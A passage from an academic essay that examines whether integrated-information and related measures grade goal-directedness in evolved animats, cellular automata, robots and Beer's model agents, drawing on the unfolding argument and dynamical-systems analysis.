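The reader also worried that if Φ rises as the environment gets more interesting, the brain may only be mirroring its surroundings. The reader suggested testing whether Φ would still rise in animats playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game with very simple rules in which two players each choose to cooperate or betray. Albantakis answered that her group hadn't measured integration in such games, and that games animats can win by reflex would produce mostly feedforward brains. The adaptive-complexity reading also predicts mostly feedforward brains for games that can be won by reflex.

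### The same behaviour from different wiring

Albantakis's two animats play equally well, but they don't make exactly the same moves. It's possible to build two animats that do. For example, an animat with no sensors could take two steps left and then two steps right, forever. Its one motor moves it left when the motor is 0 and right when it is 1. Two hidden nodes are enough to control it, and they can be wired in at least two ways.

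In the first version, each node reads the other. Node $X$ copies $Y$, and $Y$ takes the opposite of $X$:

$$X'=Y,\qquad Y'=1-X$$

Starting from 00, the pair $XY$ goes through 00, 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. In the second version, node $A$ flips at every step and node $B$ changes only when $A$ is 1:

$$A'=1-A,\qquad B'=A\oplus B$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. The pair $BA$ goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00. In both versions the first digit runs 0, 0, 1, 1, so a motor that copies it produces the same patrol. The measures for the two hidden nodes are:

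| Hidden nodes | Predictive information | Φ, 2011 version | Φ^Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Y$, each reading the other | 2 bits | 2 bits | above 0 |
| $A$ and $B$, with no signal from $B$ to $A$ | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

Both circuits have two nodes and four states in a single cycle, and no observer could tell the animats apart by their movements. Predictive information is the same for both circuits, but the two versions of Φ differ between them because both versions depend on which pattern of 0s and 1s represents each stage of the patrol.

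*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) demonstrates such twins. (A philosophical zombie behaves exactly like a conscious being but experiences nothing.) The two systems have the same size and matching state transitions, but the feedforward one has a Φ of zero. The paper concludes that a computation doesn't determine Φ, which depends on how the system represents that computation internally. This doesn't imply that every recurrent brain has a feedforward twin of equal size.

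If the network can be any size, though, such twins always exist in principle. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) starts from this point. Feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes. So for any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same input-output behavior, often with many more neurons.

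In the block game we can count the extra nodes. If an animat's hidden nodes start each trial in the same state, its next move depends only on what its two sensors have shown so far, over at most 36 steps. Two chains of 35 nodes can hold the earlier readings, and a third chain of 35 can mark how far the trial has run. That makes 105 nodes in place of at most four, and signals travel through them in only one direction. A table then assigns a move to each history of sensor readings. There are about $5\times10^{21}$ possible full-length histories, but a deterministic animat facing 128 blocks meets at most 128 of them, so fewer than 5,000 entries would cover every step of its trials. This brain would catch and avoid exactly the same blocks as the original, but its Φ^Max would be zero.

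Φ can also be raised as high as the builder likes without changing a network's output. Doerig and colleagues describe how to do this by inserting a highly integrated device into a feedforward network, then adding a second stage that undoes the device's effect on the signal. Counting only the nodes that affect behaviour, a remedy that the surplus in the maze runners might suggest, would not exclude the device, because the signal passes through it and disabling it would ruin the animat's performance.

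Doerig and colleagues aim the argument at theories of consciousness. Their premises are that:

- the science of consciousness relies on physical measurements based on subjective reports;
- every recurrent system has feedforward equivalents;
- systems with the same input-output function give the same results in every experiment that doesn't look inside them;
- and researchers can't use brain activity as a prior sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what they want to discover.

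If all four hold, then a theory that ties consciousness to feedback is either false or beyond testing.

If goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour, the twins have it to the same degree, and a measure that gives them different values can't be grading it. If it is a matter of inner organisation, Φ^Max may be right to give them different values, but its correlation with fitness is no longer evidence that it is, since the twins are equally fit. The three-step inference requires success to be evidence of goal-directedness, and on this second view it needn't be.

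One reply is that real brains have limited space and energy, so evolution will often favour recurrent wiring. Doerig and colleagues accept this, and for that reason they expect Φ to correlate with efficient information processing, though not always, since feedforward networks are more efficient at recognising images. The limit of four hidden nodes likewise favours recurrent wiring in the block catchers. But these constraints explain a correlation with getting a lot of processing out of few parts, which is close to the definition of adaptive complexity. And in Task 1, the unintegrated brains that played perfectly used two hidden nodes, as few as any perfect player.

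A better reply is that the two brains are equivalent only over a finite horizon. If a block took 50 steps to fall, the brain with the long chains would run out of memory, while the recurrent one might carry on as before. Goal-directedness is at least partly a disposition to succeed in circumstances that haven't come up yet, so the brains differ in a way that matters. I find this persuasive against lookup tables, but it doesn't help with the patrolling twins, which match forever. It also favours lasting memory, which doesn't require integration.

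One can also reject the fourth premise. Even if it holds for consciousness, nothing generally rules out looking inside an animat to find out whether it has goals. Researchers know its complete wiring, and people ordinarily take inner workings into account. Many would say that a chess program that compares the outcomes of possible moves is trying to win in a sense that a book of stored moves isn't, even if both play the same game. But the relevant difference seems to be the comparison of outcomes, which a feedforward circuit can do to a fixed depth and a network full of loops may not do at all.

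Other critics of the unfolding argument appeal to first-person experience. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reject this appeal in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. Albantakis also relies on experience when she cites our own case as proof that intrinsic goals exist. We may well have intrinsic goals, but that doesn't tell us which feature of our brains is responsible for them, and an animat can't report on its experience.

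### High integration where nothing is pursued

Some systems have high scores but no task to succeed at, unlike the successful animats with low scores discussed so far. Albantakis and Tononi calculated Φ^Max for elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed table determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Eight patterns are possible, so there are $2^8=256$ tables, or rules, which reduce to 88 once mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 are treated as the same. The researchers joined the ends of each row to form a ring, mostly of five or six cells.

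The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted these rules into four classes by what they usually do from a random start. Class I rules settle into a uniform state, class II rules settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, class III rules behave chaotically, and class IV rules mix order and randomness. Class I rules had a Φ^Max at or near zero, and the highest values occurred among class III rules.

In a ring of five cells running rule 170, each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, so the pattern moves around the ring without changing. The ring's average Φ^Max is 1, compared with 1.13 for the fittest animat in the hardest block game and 0.10 for the integrated animat that plays Task 1 perfectly. If Φ^Max measured goal-directedness on a common scale, the ring would be ten times as goal-directed as the perfect Task 1 player.

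Rule 106 is an even more extreme case. Under this rule, a ring of five cells that are all 0 stays that way forever. Yet in this state the ring has a high Φ^Max and all 31 concepts that five cells can have, more than twice the maximum of 15 for these animats. Albantakis and Tononi welcome such results, because Φ^Max is supposed to describe what a system is, regardless of what it is doing.

If we flip one cell to 1 under rule 106, the 1 moves one place to the left at each step and circles the ring indefinitely. The ring never returns to all 0s, which is evidence against the idea that its goal is to stay there. A ring that follows rule 0 recovers from any disturbance in one step, because the rule turns every cell to 0 whatever came before, yet its Φ^Max is zero. I wouldn't call this second ring goal-directed either, for the same reason as with the marble in the bowl. But if the ability to return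 to an outcome is even slight evidence of goal-directedness, Φ^Max ranks the two rings in the wrong order.

In the automata, Φ^Max does track the potential for complicated dynamics. It correlated at between 0.5 and 0.6 with the longest time that a ring under the same rule can take to settle into a repeating cycle. Albantakis and Tononi ran a similar test on the final animats from all four tasks, holding the sensors constant and counting how many steps the brain took to settle, which was never more than seven. Brains with higher Φ^Max tended to take longer, with correlations from 0.39 to 0.46, though only those for Tasks 1 and 2 remained significant after correction. Settling time did not correlate with fitness. Albantakis and Tononi attribute this to a fit animat needing a rich repertoire while it interacts with the world, but not in isolation.

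The defender can restrict the scale to agents, which would exclude the automata. This is sensible, since thermometers also have a limited range. But it requires a way to recognise agents without relying on Φ^Max, and the seven feedforward champions would then have to count as agents with no goal-directedness.

### Actions that start inside the animat

Perhaps the right inner property is how far an animat's actions originate within it, rather than integration. Albantakis described this in the online discussion as the subject of her next project. She counts an action as autonomous if the current sensor input doesn't fully determine it, so a choice based on memory qualifies. She mentioned an animat that follows a block, turns the other way and then follows it again. It could only do this because its response depends on both its internal state and its sensor input.

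*When is an action caused from within?* (2019) applies this to block-catching animats. It uses a formal method for finding what actually caused a particular event in a network to identify the causes of the animats' movements, then traces the causes of those causes back in time. The animats evolved with different sensors and in games of different difficulty. Measures of how far internal factors caused their actions varied consistently with these conditions, as predicted. These measures capture internal control more directly than Φ^Max does, but they also vary with the body and the task.

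A measure of internal causation and Albantakis's criterion of integration can also disagree about the same animat. The two patrolling twins have no sensors, so all their actions have internal causes, and a measure of internal causation should give both the highest score. By the integration criterion, only one of them contains an autonomous entity.

If the patroller instead tossed a coin at each step, someone who thinks autonomy is the ability to do otherwise would call it more autonomous than before. Albantakis would call it less autonomous, because she thinks an action is autonomous when the agent's own structure determines it, and that structure does not determine noise. She remarks that a good friend can easily predict a decision that is really your own.

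Whichever sense we choose, the patroller is a poor example of goal-directedness. If a wall blocks its path, it keeps stepping into the wall on schedule. A block catcher is a better example because the blocks affect what it does, and an animat whose movements had only internal causes would miss most of them. Internal causation therefore can't measure goal-directedness on its own, since the behaviour of an agent that pursues something in a changing world must depend partly on that world.

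## Experiments that select for the measures directly

In the evolution experiments discussed so far, the task score or survival decided which agents reproduced, and researchers computed the measures afterwards. Researchers can also select for a measure by letting it affect which animats reproduce, which is closer to a causal test. If the measure grades goal-directedness, increasing it should produce animats that pursue something, or improve those that already do. If it rises only because adaptation requires processing, increasing it may produce processing that does nothing useful.

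A measure can be a reliable indicator of a property but stop being one when it is selected for directly. If selection for Φ produced animats that have high Φ but pursue nothing, they would be counterexamples to a scale of goal-directedness based on Φ, even if Φ and fitness rise together whenever selection acts on the task. If animats selected for a measure instead got better at their task, the result would be harder to interpret, because they may simply have gained the memory that the task requires.

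### A bonus on top of the task score

Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, used measures as targets because evolving populations often get stuck. In the block game, only about 10% find an optimal solution, and the rest usually stall at about 80% of maximal fitness. Getting further may take two mutations, the first of which brings no benefit by itself. For example, one might create a node that stores the block's direction, and the other might connect that node to the motors.

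Their remedy was to multiply the usual fitness by a bonus:

$$\omega=1.1^{\alpha}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}}+1\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is performance (in the block game, the number of blocks out of 80 that the animat handles correctly), $\kappa$ is the measure, and $\kappa_{\max}$ is its highest theoretical value. Each additional correct block multiplies fitness by 1.1, and the bonus can at most double it. Raising a measure from zero to its maximum therefore increases fitness about as much as handling seven more blocks correctly.

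Even a small bonus can make an otherwise neutral mutation much more likely to spread. Suppose the new memory node raises representation (R) from zero to 0.2 bits, out of a possible 4. In a population of 100, a neutral mutation has a 1% chance of spreading to everyone. The bonus gives this mutation a 5% advantage, which raises its chance to about 9% if parents are drawn in proportion to fitness. The memory node is then much more likely to be present when the second mutation occurs.

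But the bonus doesn't depend on which blocks the animat should catch, so an experimenter who wanted it to catch the large ones instead could use the same bonus and expect the same help.

Schossau and colleagues deliberately chose measures that are independent of success in this way. They note that an agent may represent an approaching threat and not respond to it, or do well by reflex without representing anything. If a measure did predict performance, they argue, it would be a stand-in for fitness, and rewarding it would add nothing to the search. The bonus is therefore useful for search because the measure can vary independently of success, but this independence also makes the measure doubtful as a scale of goal-directedness.

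### Which bonuses helped

The researchers tried eight measures, one at a time, with 128 runs of 10,000 generations for each condition. Four were atomic Φ, R, sensorimotor information, and the mutual information between the sensors' states at one step and the next. The other four described only the structure of the brain or its genome: genome length, the density of connections, their sparseness, and the diameter of the network, which is the longest of the shortest paths between any two nodes.

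Besides the block game, the experiments included a task with no environment. The brain received a bit that alternated between 0 and 1 for 500 steps, and had to produce a sequence of 0s and 1s that was as random as possible. A standard compression program provided the score, since regular sequences compress more than random-looking ones. All the gates were deterministic, so the brain had no source of randomness. R did not apply to this task because there was no environment to represent.

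Atomic Φ and network diameter helped in both tasks, and R helped in the block game. Populations selected for these measures as well as performance adapted faster and ended with better average performance than those selected for performance alone. The paper is inconsistent about some of the structural measures. In its results section, genome length and sparseness gave the biggest gains in the block game and density did harm there, but its conclusion lists density among the measures that generally help and ranks sparseness below it.

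Schossau and colleagues found that rewarding network diameter, the longest path through a network, improved evolution just as rewarding atomic Φ did. They chose diameter because signals stay longer in a brain that takes longer to cross, which extends short-term memory. They recommend it over atomic Φ and R for this purpose because it takes much less computation. Diameter is a useful control because nobody would propose it as a scale of goal-directedness. Faster adaptation under a bonus for Φ is therefore weak evidence that Φ has anything to do with goals.

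The random-number task supports the same conclusion. It is scored on a statistical property of the output, and a brain that produces a hard-to-compress string isn't obviously pursuing a goal. Both this task and the block game require memory and logic, so if selecting for a measure helps with both, it seems to improve general processing.

Both versions of predictive information, by contrast, made perfect performance rarer in both tasks. Schossau and colleagues explain that these measures favour reactive behaviour, in which the current sensor reading determines what happens next, whereas the tasks require memory. This agrees with the block-game experiments under ordinary selection, where sensorimotor information fell while the animats were still improving. Schossau and colleagues suggest that a longer time delay, or a version that includes the motors' previous state, might do better.

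The researchers expect the value of every bonus to depend on the task, which is a problem for a defender who drops predictive information and keeps Φ as the scale. They say R might be useless in a classification task that needs no internal representation, and atomic Φ might become meaningless where nothing has to be integrated. The adaptive-complexity reading predicts this dependence, but a scale of goal-directedness should not become meaningless when an easier task replaces a harder one.

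### More representation without better performance

Later work focused on R. *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems* (Kirkpatrick, 2021) repeated the block-game experiment on a larger scale, with 800 runs per condition and 40,000 generations. The R bonus again gave significantly better performance.

The bonus did not help every kind of brain, though. Kirkpatrick compared three kinds in which arithmetic and logical formulas do the computing:

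- a Markov brain whose gates evaluate such formulas;
- a "forest", in which each output and each hidden node has its own formula;
- a "vector" brain, in which a single formula updates all the nodes together.

Each evolved in the block game and in a second task, where the brain receives two numbers separated by several steps of noise and has to report whether the second is larger.

In all three, the bonus led to more representation than ordinary selection did. Only the vector brain became clearly better at a task, and only in the block game. The forest, which already had the most representation without the bonus, gained even more but did not perform significantly better. Kirkpatrick concludes that rewarding R helps systems that struggle to form representations.

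Of these experiments, the forest result separates the two readings most clearly, because the researcher raised R directly and kept the task the same. If R graded goal-directedness, the forests with the bonus would be more goal-directed than those without it, even though they were no better at the only task they had evolved to do. On the other reading, the extra R is information that the forests store but that doesn't help them with the task.

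Kirkpatrick also investigated why the bonus works when it does. In 500 runs per condition with Markov brains that could use many kinds of gate, the bonus made no noticeable difference to the mix of gates. About 8% of the connections between nodes formed feedback loops of one or two steps, with or without the bonus. Brains evolved with it had about half a gate more on average. The bonus did change the path of evolution, in that mutations along the lines of descent came with larger changes in both R and performance. Kirkpatrick attributes most of the benefit to this change in evolutionary dynamics, but leaves room for other causes. If that is right, the bonus mainly makes good solutions easier to find, and the brains that evolve with it are built much like the others.

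Two of Kirkpatrick's results are more favourable to R, since they concern success under new conditions. When animats faced block sizes or sensor gaps they had not evolved with, every significant difference favoured those that had evolved with the bonus. Populations that evolved with the bonus on a small sample of the 64 possible trials could also do about as well on the full set as populations that had evolved on all of them. But the bonus made no significant difference to how well animats coped when Kirkpatrick added noise to their sensors after evolution.

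The bonus may also have an unfair advantage when trials are few, because R depends on the experimenter's list of features. Kirkpatrick advises choosing features that matter for the task, such as the direction to the goal in a maze. A population that earns a bonus for storing this information gets hints about the task that a few trials might not provide. The hints don't show how to use the information, but they narrow the search considerably. Some of the apparent ability to generalise may therefore come from this list. Atomic Φ doesn't use such a list, so its benefits need a different explanation.

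### Selection for a measure alone

In all these experiments the task score remained part of fitness, so the animats were always under pressure to succeed. Schossau and colleagues also removed the task score and selected for each measure by itself. Each measure rose, as expected. In the random-number task, only atomic Φ had a measurable effect on performance, and it was very small.

They suggest that the exception arises because a brain needs some flow of information to have any Φ, and without selection for a particular behaviour, that flow is effectively random. The task happens to reward randomness, so even this small gain doesn't require the brain to be directed at producing random numbers.

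Selecting for atomic Φ also raised R somewhat, and selecting for R somewhat raised atomic Φ. Schossau and colleagues suppose that forming representations requires some integration, even when the animat doesn't use the representations to perform better. Two proposed scales of goal-directedness can therefore rise together, and seem to confirm each other, even when the animat performs no better.

This kind of selection also exposes a flaw in the three-step inference. When atomic Φ is the whole scoring rule, it determines an animat's fitness, so the two rankings agree perfectly and step 1 holds as strongly as possible. Step 2 treats fitness as success at a goal, which would now be having a high Φ. By step 3, these animats should be the best evidence yet that Φ grades goal-directedness, but they provide none, because the experimenter created the correlation by choosing the rule.

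A defender might reply that animats selected for Φ alone have goals other than the one the researchers tested. Poor performance at one task can't exclude that, but the defender would need evidence of those goals besides the high Φ.

### Information as an objective for robots

The idea that information could guide behaviour without a task score is older than these experiments. Linsker's "Infomax" principle holds that neural structures evolve to preserve as much information as possible, within their constraints. Adami cites several robot experiments in support of it. In one, a robot combined sight and touch to grab an object, and in another, five robots moved in a coordinated way. But he writes that it is "not at all clear" whether maximising information will lead to appropriate behaviour.

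Adami's main objection to selecting for predictive information is that agents can also rely on memory. In a model by Rivoire and Leibler, a population grows fastest when its members extract as much information as they can from a changing environment, but only if every member perceives the environment in the same way and has no other source of information. Adami's example is an agent that has learned its route by heart. It can have high fitness and low predictive information, so selection for predictive information would work against it.

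Rivoire and Leibler found another quantity that does maximise growth, namely the information between sensors and subsequent actions given the previous sensor state. This result holds only if the agent already acts optimally, so it can't explain how agents came to act that way. Adami observes that it could apply only at the endpoint of evolution, and concludes that no general formula ties these quantities directly to fitness.

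Predictive information has looked most promising as an objective in robotics. Adami recounts that Ay and colleagues used it in 2008 to characterise the behaviour of an autonomous robot. Schossau and colleagues cite that work as showing that increasing the information between successive sensor states can help create meaningful behaviour.

It is easy to see why this objective encourages exploration, since it rewards sensor readings that are varied but predictable. Suppose a robot lives on a ring of eight cells, its sensor shows which cell it is in, and one cell contains a charger. Over a long period, four simple behaviours compare as follows:

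| Behaviour | Predictive information | Time at the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the charger | 0 bits | 100% |
| Shuttles between the charger and the next cell | 1 bit | 50% |
| Steps left or right at random | 2 bits | 12.5% |
| Walks steadily around the ring | 3 bits | 12.5% |

A robot that maximises predictive information will tour the ring forever, which is orderly behaviour that nobody had to specify a destination for. But a robot that finds the charger and stays there scores zero, lower than even the robot that moves at random, because its sensor readings stop changing. When an agent's goal is a fixed state, reaching it removes the variation that the measure depends on.

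The touring robot fits neither reading well. It doesn't tend to reach or return to any place, as a goal-directed system usually would, although its movement isn't aimless either. It also has no task or niche for its processing to serve, which the definition of adaptive complexity requires. Both sides could say that varied but predictable experience is itself the outcome. Predictive information would then grade success at that outcome by definition, as the distance from the last door grades success in the maze. That would make it a reasonable scale for explorers, but the robot at the charger would still score lowest.

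Combining the measure with an external reward is one way to get both exploration and a goal. In 2013, Zahedi, Martius and Ay tested this by adding one-step predictive information to the reward of learning agents. Schossau and colleagues describe the success of this approach as minor. They made their own bonus multiplicative because multiplication gives more weight to both helpful and harmful mutations.

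Adding an information bonus to the reward can favor the wrong behavior, as the ring shows. If the robot earns one point for each step at the charger plus $w$ points for each bit of predictive information, staying at the charger earns 1 point per step and touring the ring earns $1/8+3w$. Once $w$ exceeds about 0.29, touring endlessly scores higher than staying, even though the robot spends seven eighths of its time away from the charger. If the bonus multiplies the reward instead, as in Schossau's formula, touring earns at most $1/8\times 2=0.25$, while remaining at the charger earns 1.

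Multiplication limits how much of the goal the robot can give up for information, but it doesn't make the information useful, and both forms of predictive information did harm in the animat experiments even as multipliers. A bonus for predictive information could help a robot that hasn't yet found the charger, because touring the ring takes it to every cell. The bonus would help just as much if the reward were in any other cell.

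## Dynamical analyses of single evolved agents

Two robots on the ring can behave identically for most of a lap even if one would tour forever and the other would stop at the charger. Their information scores over that stretch are the same. Telling them apart requires finding out what makes each robot move and what would make it stop. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer evolved simple agents for this kind of study and worked out in detail how a single one did its task. His agents closely resemble the animats, and Marstaller and colleagues adapted their block game from one of his tasks.

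### State spaces, attractors and bifurcations

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, called the state space, and a rule for how the state changes over time. For a marble in a bowl, a state is a position and a velocity, and as the marble rolls, its state traces a path, or trajectory, through the state space. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that the system settles into from any nearby state, and the marble's only attractor is rest at the bottom of the bowl.

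A bifurcation is a change in the number or kind of attractors as some condition varies. A standard example has one variable, $x$:

$$\dot{x}=\mu x-x^3$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. While $\mu$ is negative, $x$ goes to 0 from every starting point. When $\mu$ is 1, $x$ moves away from 0 and settles at 1 if it started above 0, or at −1 if it started below. Suppose $\mu$ rises from −1 to 1 while $x$ is still approaching 0. If $x$ is 0.01 in one run and −0.01 in another when $\mu$ passes zero, the difference will grow until the two runs end at opposite attractors.

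An agent and its world form a single system of this kind, because the agent's movements affect what its sensors detect next. The system's state includes the neurons, the body and the objects nearby, and the agent's behaviour is a trajectory of the whole system. Researchers can also analyse the agent separately by holding its sensory input fixed and finding the attractors for that input. During real behaviour the input keeps changing, so the agent's state is always moving toward some attractor but seldom reaches it.

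### The agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed an agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. It is a disc 30 units wide that moves sideways, with seven rays for measuring distances to objects above. Each ray drives a sensory neuron. The sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which also connect to each other, and these drive two motor neurons that push in opposite directions. Each neuron follows the equation

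$$\tau_i\dot{s}_i=-s_i+\sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big)+I_i$$

where $s_i$ is the neuron's state, $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$, and $I_i$ is the sensory input. The function $\sigma$ squashes its argument into the range from 0 to 1, and $g_j$ and $\theta_j$ set how readily neuron $j$ becomes active. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. The 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent make 16 variables in all.

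An evolutionary algorithm tuned these parameters. Each agent faced 24 falls, and its score depended only on its final horizontal distance from the object. It scored higher by ending closer to circles and farther from diamonds. Seven of 14 evolutionary runs produced agents that averaged above 90%. The best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 falls and 97.08% on 10,000 falls from random positions.

This agent first moves to centre the object in its view, then sweeps back and forth beneath it. The sweeps shrink until the agent stops if the object is a circle, but the agent makes a large movement away if it is a diamond. The main cue is width, since a corner on either side of the object triggers avoidance, while a corner pointing down at the agent has almost no effect.

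To find out when the agent decides, Beer switched the object's shape partway through the fall. If the agent still catches a circle that has become a diamond, it was already committed to the catch when the shape changed. The agent's commitment comes and goes. It is uncommitted while it first centres a circle, largely committed during the first sweep, and uncommitted again in later sweeps except when it reverses direction. The outcome becomes stable only when the catch or the avoidance is nearly complete, so no neural event earlier in the fall is the decision.

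### Why it catches and what that predicted

For every position an object could occupy, Beer calculated the velocity the agent would eventually reach if the object stayed there. The agent moves to centre the object in some regions of the visual field, moves away from it in others, and comes to rest when it is in a region near the midline. The neurons respond with a lag, so the agent overshoots the midline and turns back, which produces the sweeps. Performance drops sharply when the interneurons are made to respond faster.

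A circle's path crosses the midline three times. On the fourth approach it enters the region of rest, the agent's neural momentum (its body has none) runs out, and the agent stays under the circle. A diamond is wider, and the avoidance regions for wider objects are larger and begin higher in the visual field, so they push the diamond's path outward before it can reach the region of rest.

Beer had already noticed that the agent catches some objects it never encountered during evolution, with widths close to that of the diamond it evolved to avoid (42.4). For these objects, the region of rest has shifted upward far enough to trap the path at its third crossing. He reasoned that still wider objects should stop the agent at the second crossing and then at the first, so there should be two more ranges of width where it makes catches. He found both, one between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5 and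 another that begins gradually at about 59.

One interneuron drives the agent's left-to-right sweeps, and on the last sweep a second interneuron shuts it off early. If this early shutoff stops the agent, cutting the connection between the two interneurons just as the circle enters the region of rest should make the agent avoid the circle instead of catching it. The cut had this effect, and the agent moved away much as it does from diamonds, but one sweep later than usual.

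Such results make it hard to state what the agent's goal is, if it has one. "Catch circles and avoid diamonds" fits its behaviour on nearly all falls, and "catch narrow things and avoid wide ones" fits the role of width, but neither predicts the catches at 50 and 66 units, which the dynamical account does. The agent behaves even more strangely when objects hang still instead of falling. At one height it centres a circle and moves away from a diamond, as it should, but when the objects are closer it centres the diamond and moves away from the circle. Normally the agent would already have decided whether to catch or avoid an object by the time it was this close, so selection had no opportunity to correct the reversal.

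Beer also found no interneuron activity that stands for a circle, a corner, a width or a decision. The same interneurons are active several times during both kinds of fall. Representation (R) could still be above zero in this agent, because slow neurons depend on past input and can carry information about an object that is missing from the current sensor input. Beer warned that if "representation" means only a correlated internal state, the claim that minds compute with representations loses its empirical force. R is somewhat stricter than that, but it still measures correlation.

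One interneuron is off under most conditions, so it can carry little information over a whole fall, and a measure averaged over the fall would give it almost no weight. Yet removing it reduces circle catches from 95.08% to 88.77%, though it barely affects diamond avoidance, because the neuron matters at one point in the behaviour.

### Memory in a neuron or in the body

In a harder task, two objects fall one after the other, and the agent must catch the second if it is smaller than the first and avoid it otherwise. In a talk on joint work with Paul Williams, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer reported that both "largely disembodied" and "strongly embodied" strategies evolve. In *Information theoretic analysis of computational models*, Candadai (2021) reports that some agents store the first object's size in their body position and are just as accurate as the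 others.

A simpler version of the task shows what happens to the measures. The first object is small or large with equal probability and the second is always medium, so a perfect agent catches the second object only if the first was large. One agent stays where it is and sets a neuron based on the first object's size. Another steps left after a large object and right after a small one, and its neurons then return to rest. When the medium object appears above the starting point, the first agent's sensors give the same reading every time, whereas the second agent's sensors show the object on one side or the other, and it can act on that directly.

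| At the moment of choice | Size kept in a neuron | Size kept in body position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 100% | 100% |
| Representation of the first size | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sensorimotor information | 0 bits | 1 bit |

R misses the second agent's bodily memory at both stages of the task. Between the two objects, neither the agent's neurons nor its sensors carry information about the first object's size, so R is zero. When the second object appears, the sensors contain this information, but R subtracts any information in the sensors. Φ^Max can also miss the memory, since this agent's brain could be purely feedforward.

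Bodies can hold much more than one bit. *Backpropagation through Soft Body* (2025) paired a memoryless feedforward brain with a simulated soft body and trained the pair to reproduce an input from 1 to 17 steps earlier. Error grew with the delay, but a body built from several circles retained most of the required information about the past, while a simpler double circle did not. Morphological computation supplies all the memory here, so memory measured in the brain alone would be zero.

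Measuring the whole system would correct the value but would not grade the agents. In another talk under the same title, Beer argued that behaviour should be explained in terms of the entire brain, body and environment. If we include body position, both comparers carry one bit about the first object. Any agent that plays this game perfectly must carry that bit somewhere, so the corrected value reflects what the task demands.

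### The case against information as explanation

Some researchers in the dynamical tradition doubt that information quantities explain behaviour at all. They start from the fact that mutual information is defined over a set of trials. A single fall of one circle produces a trajectory, with causes and effects at every moment, but no mutual information between shape and movement, because neither had an alternative. The analyst has to choose the alternatives and their probabilities, and the measured value depends on that choice, much as it depended on how often the device on the track was pushed. A set with only circles and ordinary diamonds also would not reveal the odd catches at other widths.

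The value also doesn't identify the mechanism. Beer's agent responds to hanging objects in opposite ways at two heights, and the shape determines the response equally well at both. The two comparers succeed by storing the same bit in different places. Even a complete list of how much information each pair of parts shares can mislead. Suppose a sensor bit reaches the motor through two hidden nodes. One node holds a coin flip, and the other is 1 when the sensor bit differs from the coin flip. Each node alone shares 0 bits with the sensor, yet a motor that combines them by exclusive-or copies the sensor exactly. Thorniley's thesis describes "hidden" information transfer, where an influence is easier to detect at the ends of a chain than at the nodes in between. Thorniley doubts that there are good measures of the strength of an influence, and would instead use information theory to test whether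 a causal link exists.

For a scale of goal-directedness, the most serious objection is that an information value doesn't show how behaviour is steered or corrected. As with the agents that moved toward food or away from it, we can't tell from the value which way the agent will go or what it would do after a disturbance. We can learn such things from Beer's velocity fields. They show which way the agent tends to move for any position of the object, and together with the neurons' current state they explain its mistakes as well as its successes.

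Dynamical analysis also depends partly on the analyst's choices. Beer could not picture all 16 dimensions, so he tried different projections until one combination of three variables showed the winding paths clearly. His analysis also began with the 24 falls used in evolution. These choices affect what the analyst notices, but the agent's equations stay the same whichever objects fall, so the account could make predictions about widths that the original trials did not include.

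### How the two descriptions connect

Beer calls information theory and dynamical systems theory distinct mathematical lenses on the same system, each of which yields its own kind of explanation. He and Williams had already used information theory in *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents* (Williams and Beer, 2010). In 2015 they published an information-theoretic analysis and a dynamical analysis of a single agent that does the relational task, and compared the results.

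For the information analysis, they ran many trials with different sizes of the first object, which this agent watches passively. At each moment they computed how much information each neuron's state carried about that size, so they could trace where the information travelled and which neurons still held it after the object had gone. They did the same for relative size, which determines the right response, while the second object fell.

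The dynamical analysis treated the sensory input as fixed at each instant to find the agent's attractors. Early in the second fall, the trajectories from all trials head toward a single attractor. As the object approaches and the input changes, a bifurcation leaves two attractors, and the trajectories split into one bundle that ends in catches and another that ends in avoidances.

This separation connects the two analyses, because one neuron carries the most information about relative size when the two bundles are farthest apart. While the bundles overlap, the same neural state occurs in both kinds of trial, so observing it leaves the relative size uncertain. Once they have separated, observing the state identifies the kind of trial.

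The bifurcation explains how a small difference in state becomes a difference in behavior, but from the geometry alone an observer would see only two bundles of trajectories separating. Information analysis can establish that the split follows the relative size of the two objects, rather than the size of the second alone, and it can locate the memory before anything visible happens. Mutual information also applies to systems with quite different parts, so it is useful for comparing an agent that stores its memory in a neuron with one that stores it in its body.

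This is a good answer to the charge that information analysis explains nothing. The analysis still depends on a set of trials, but the choice of set isn't arbitrary if it consists of the situations the agent evolved in and the analyst states this. The answer gives less support to the idea of a scale. The connection was informative because a curve for a particular neuron and a particular feature lined up with events in the dynamics, and averaging all the curves into one number removes that detail. Using only the peak for relative size doesn't help either, because every agent that makes the right choice must separate the two cases by the end, if only in where its body is.

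### Autonomy without a function

Everything so far concerns how well an agent does something and by what means. The enactive tradition, which grounds mind in how living things maintain themselves, holds that this omits what matters most. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a leading enactive author, argues that autonomy is not a matter of function. In his view, a robot's task belongs to its designer, however well the robot performs it, unless the robot's own organisation makes some outcomes better or worse for the robot.

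*On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* similarly argues that dynamical research has explained how cognitive agents work but not what makes anything cognitive. It rejects definitions based on behaviour. Its own definition requires a web of sensorimotor patterns that depend on one another for stability, and regulation that compensates for threats to that web. For instance, a habit of foraging might persist only while certain habits of exploring persist, and the agent would then act to keep both going.

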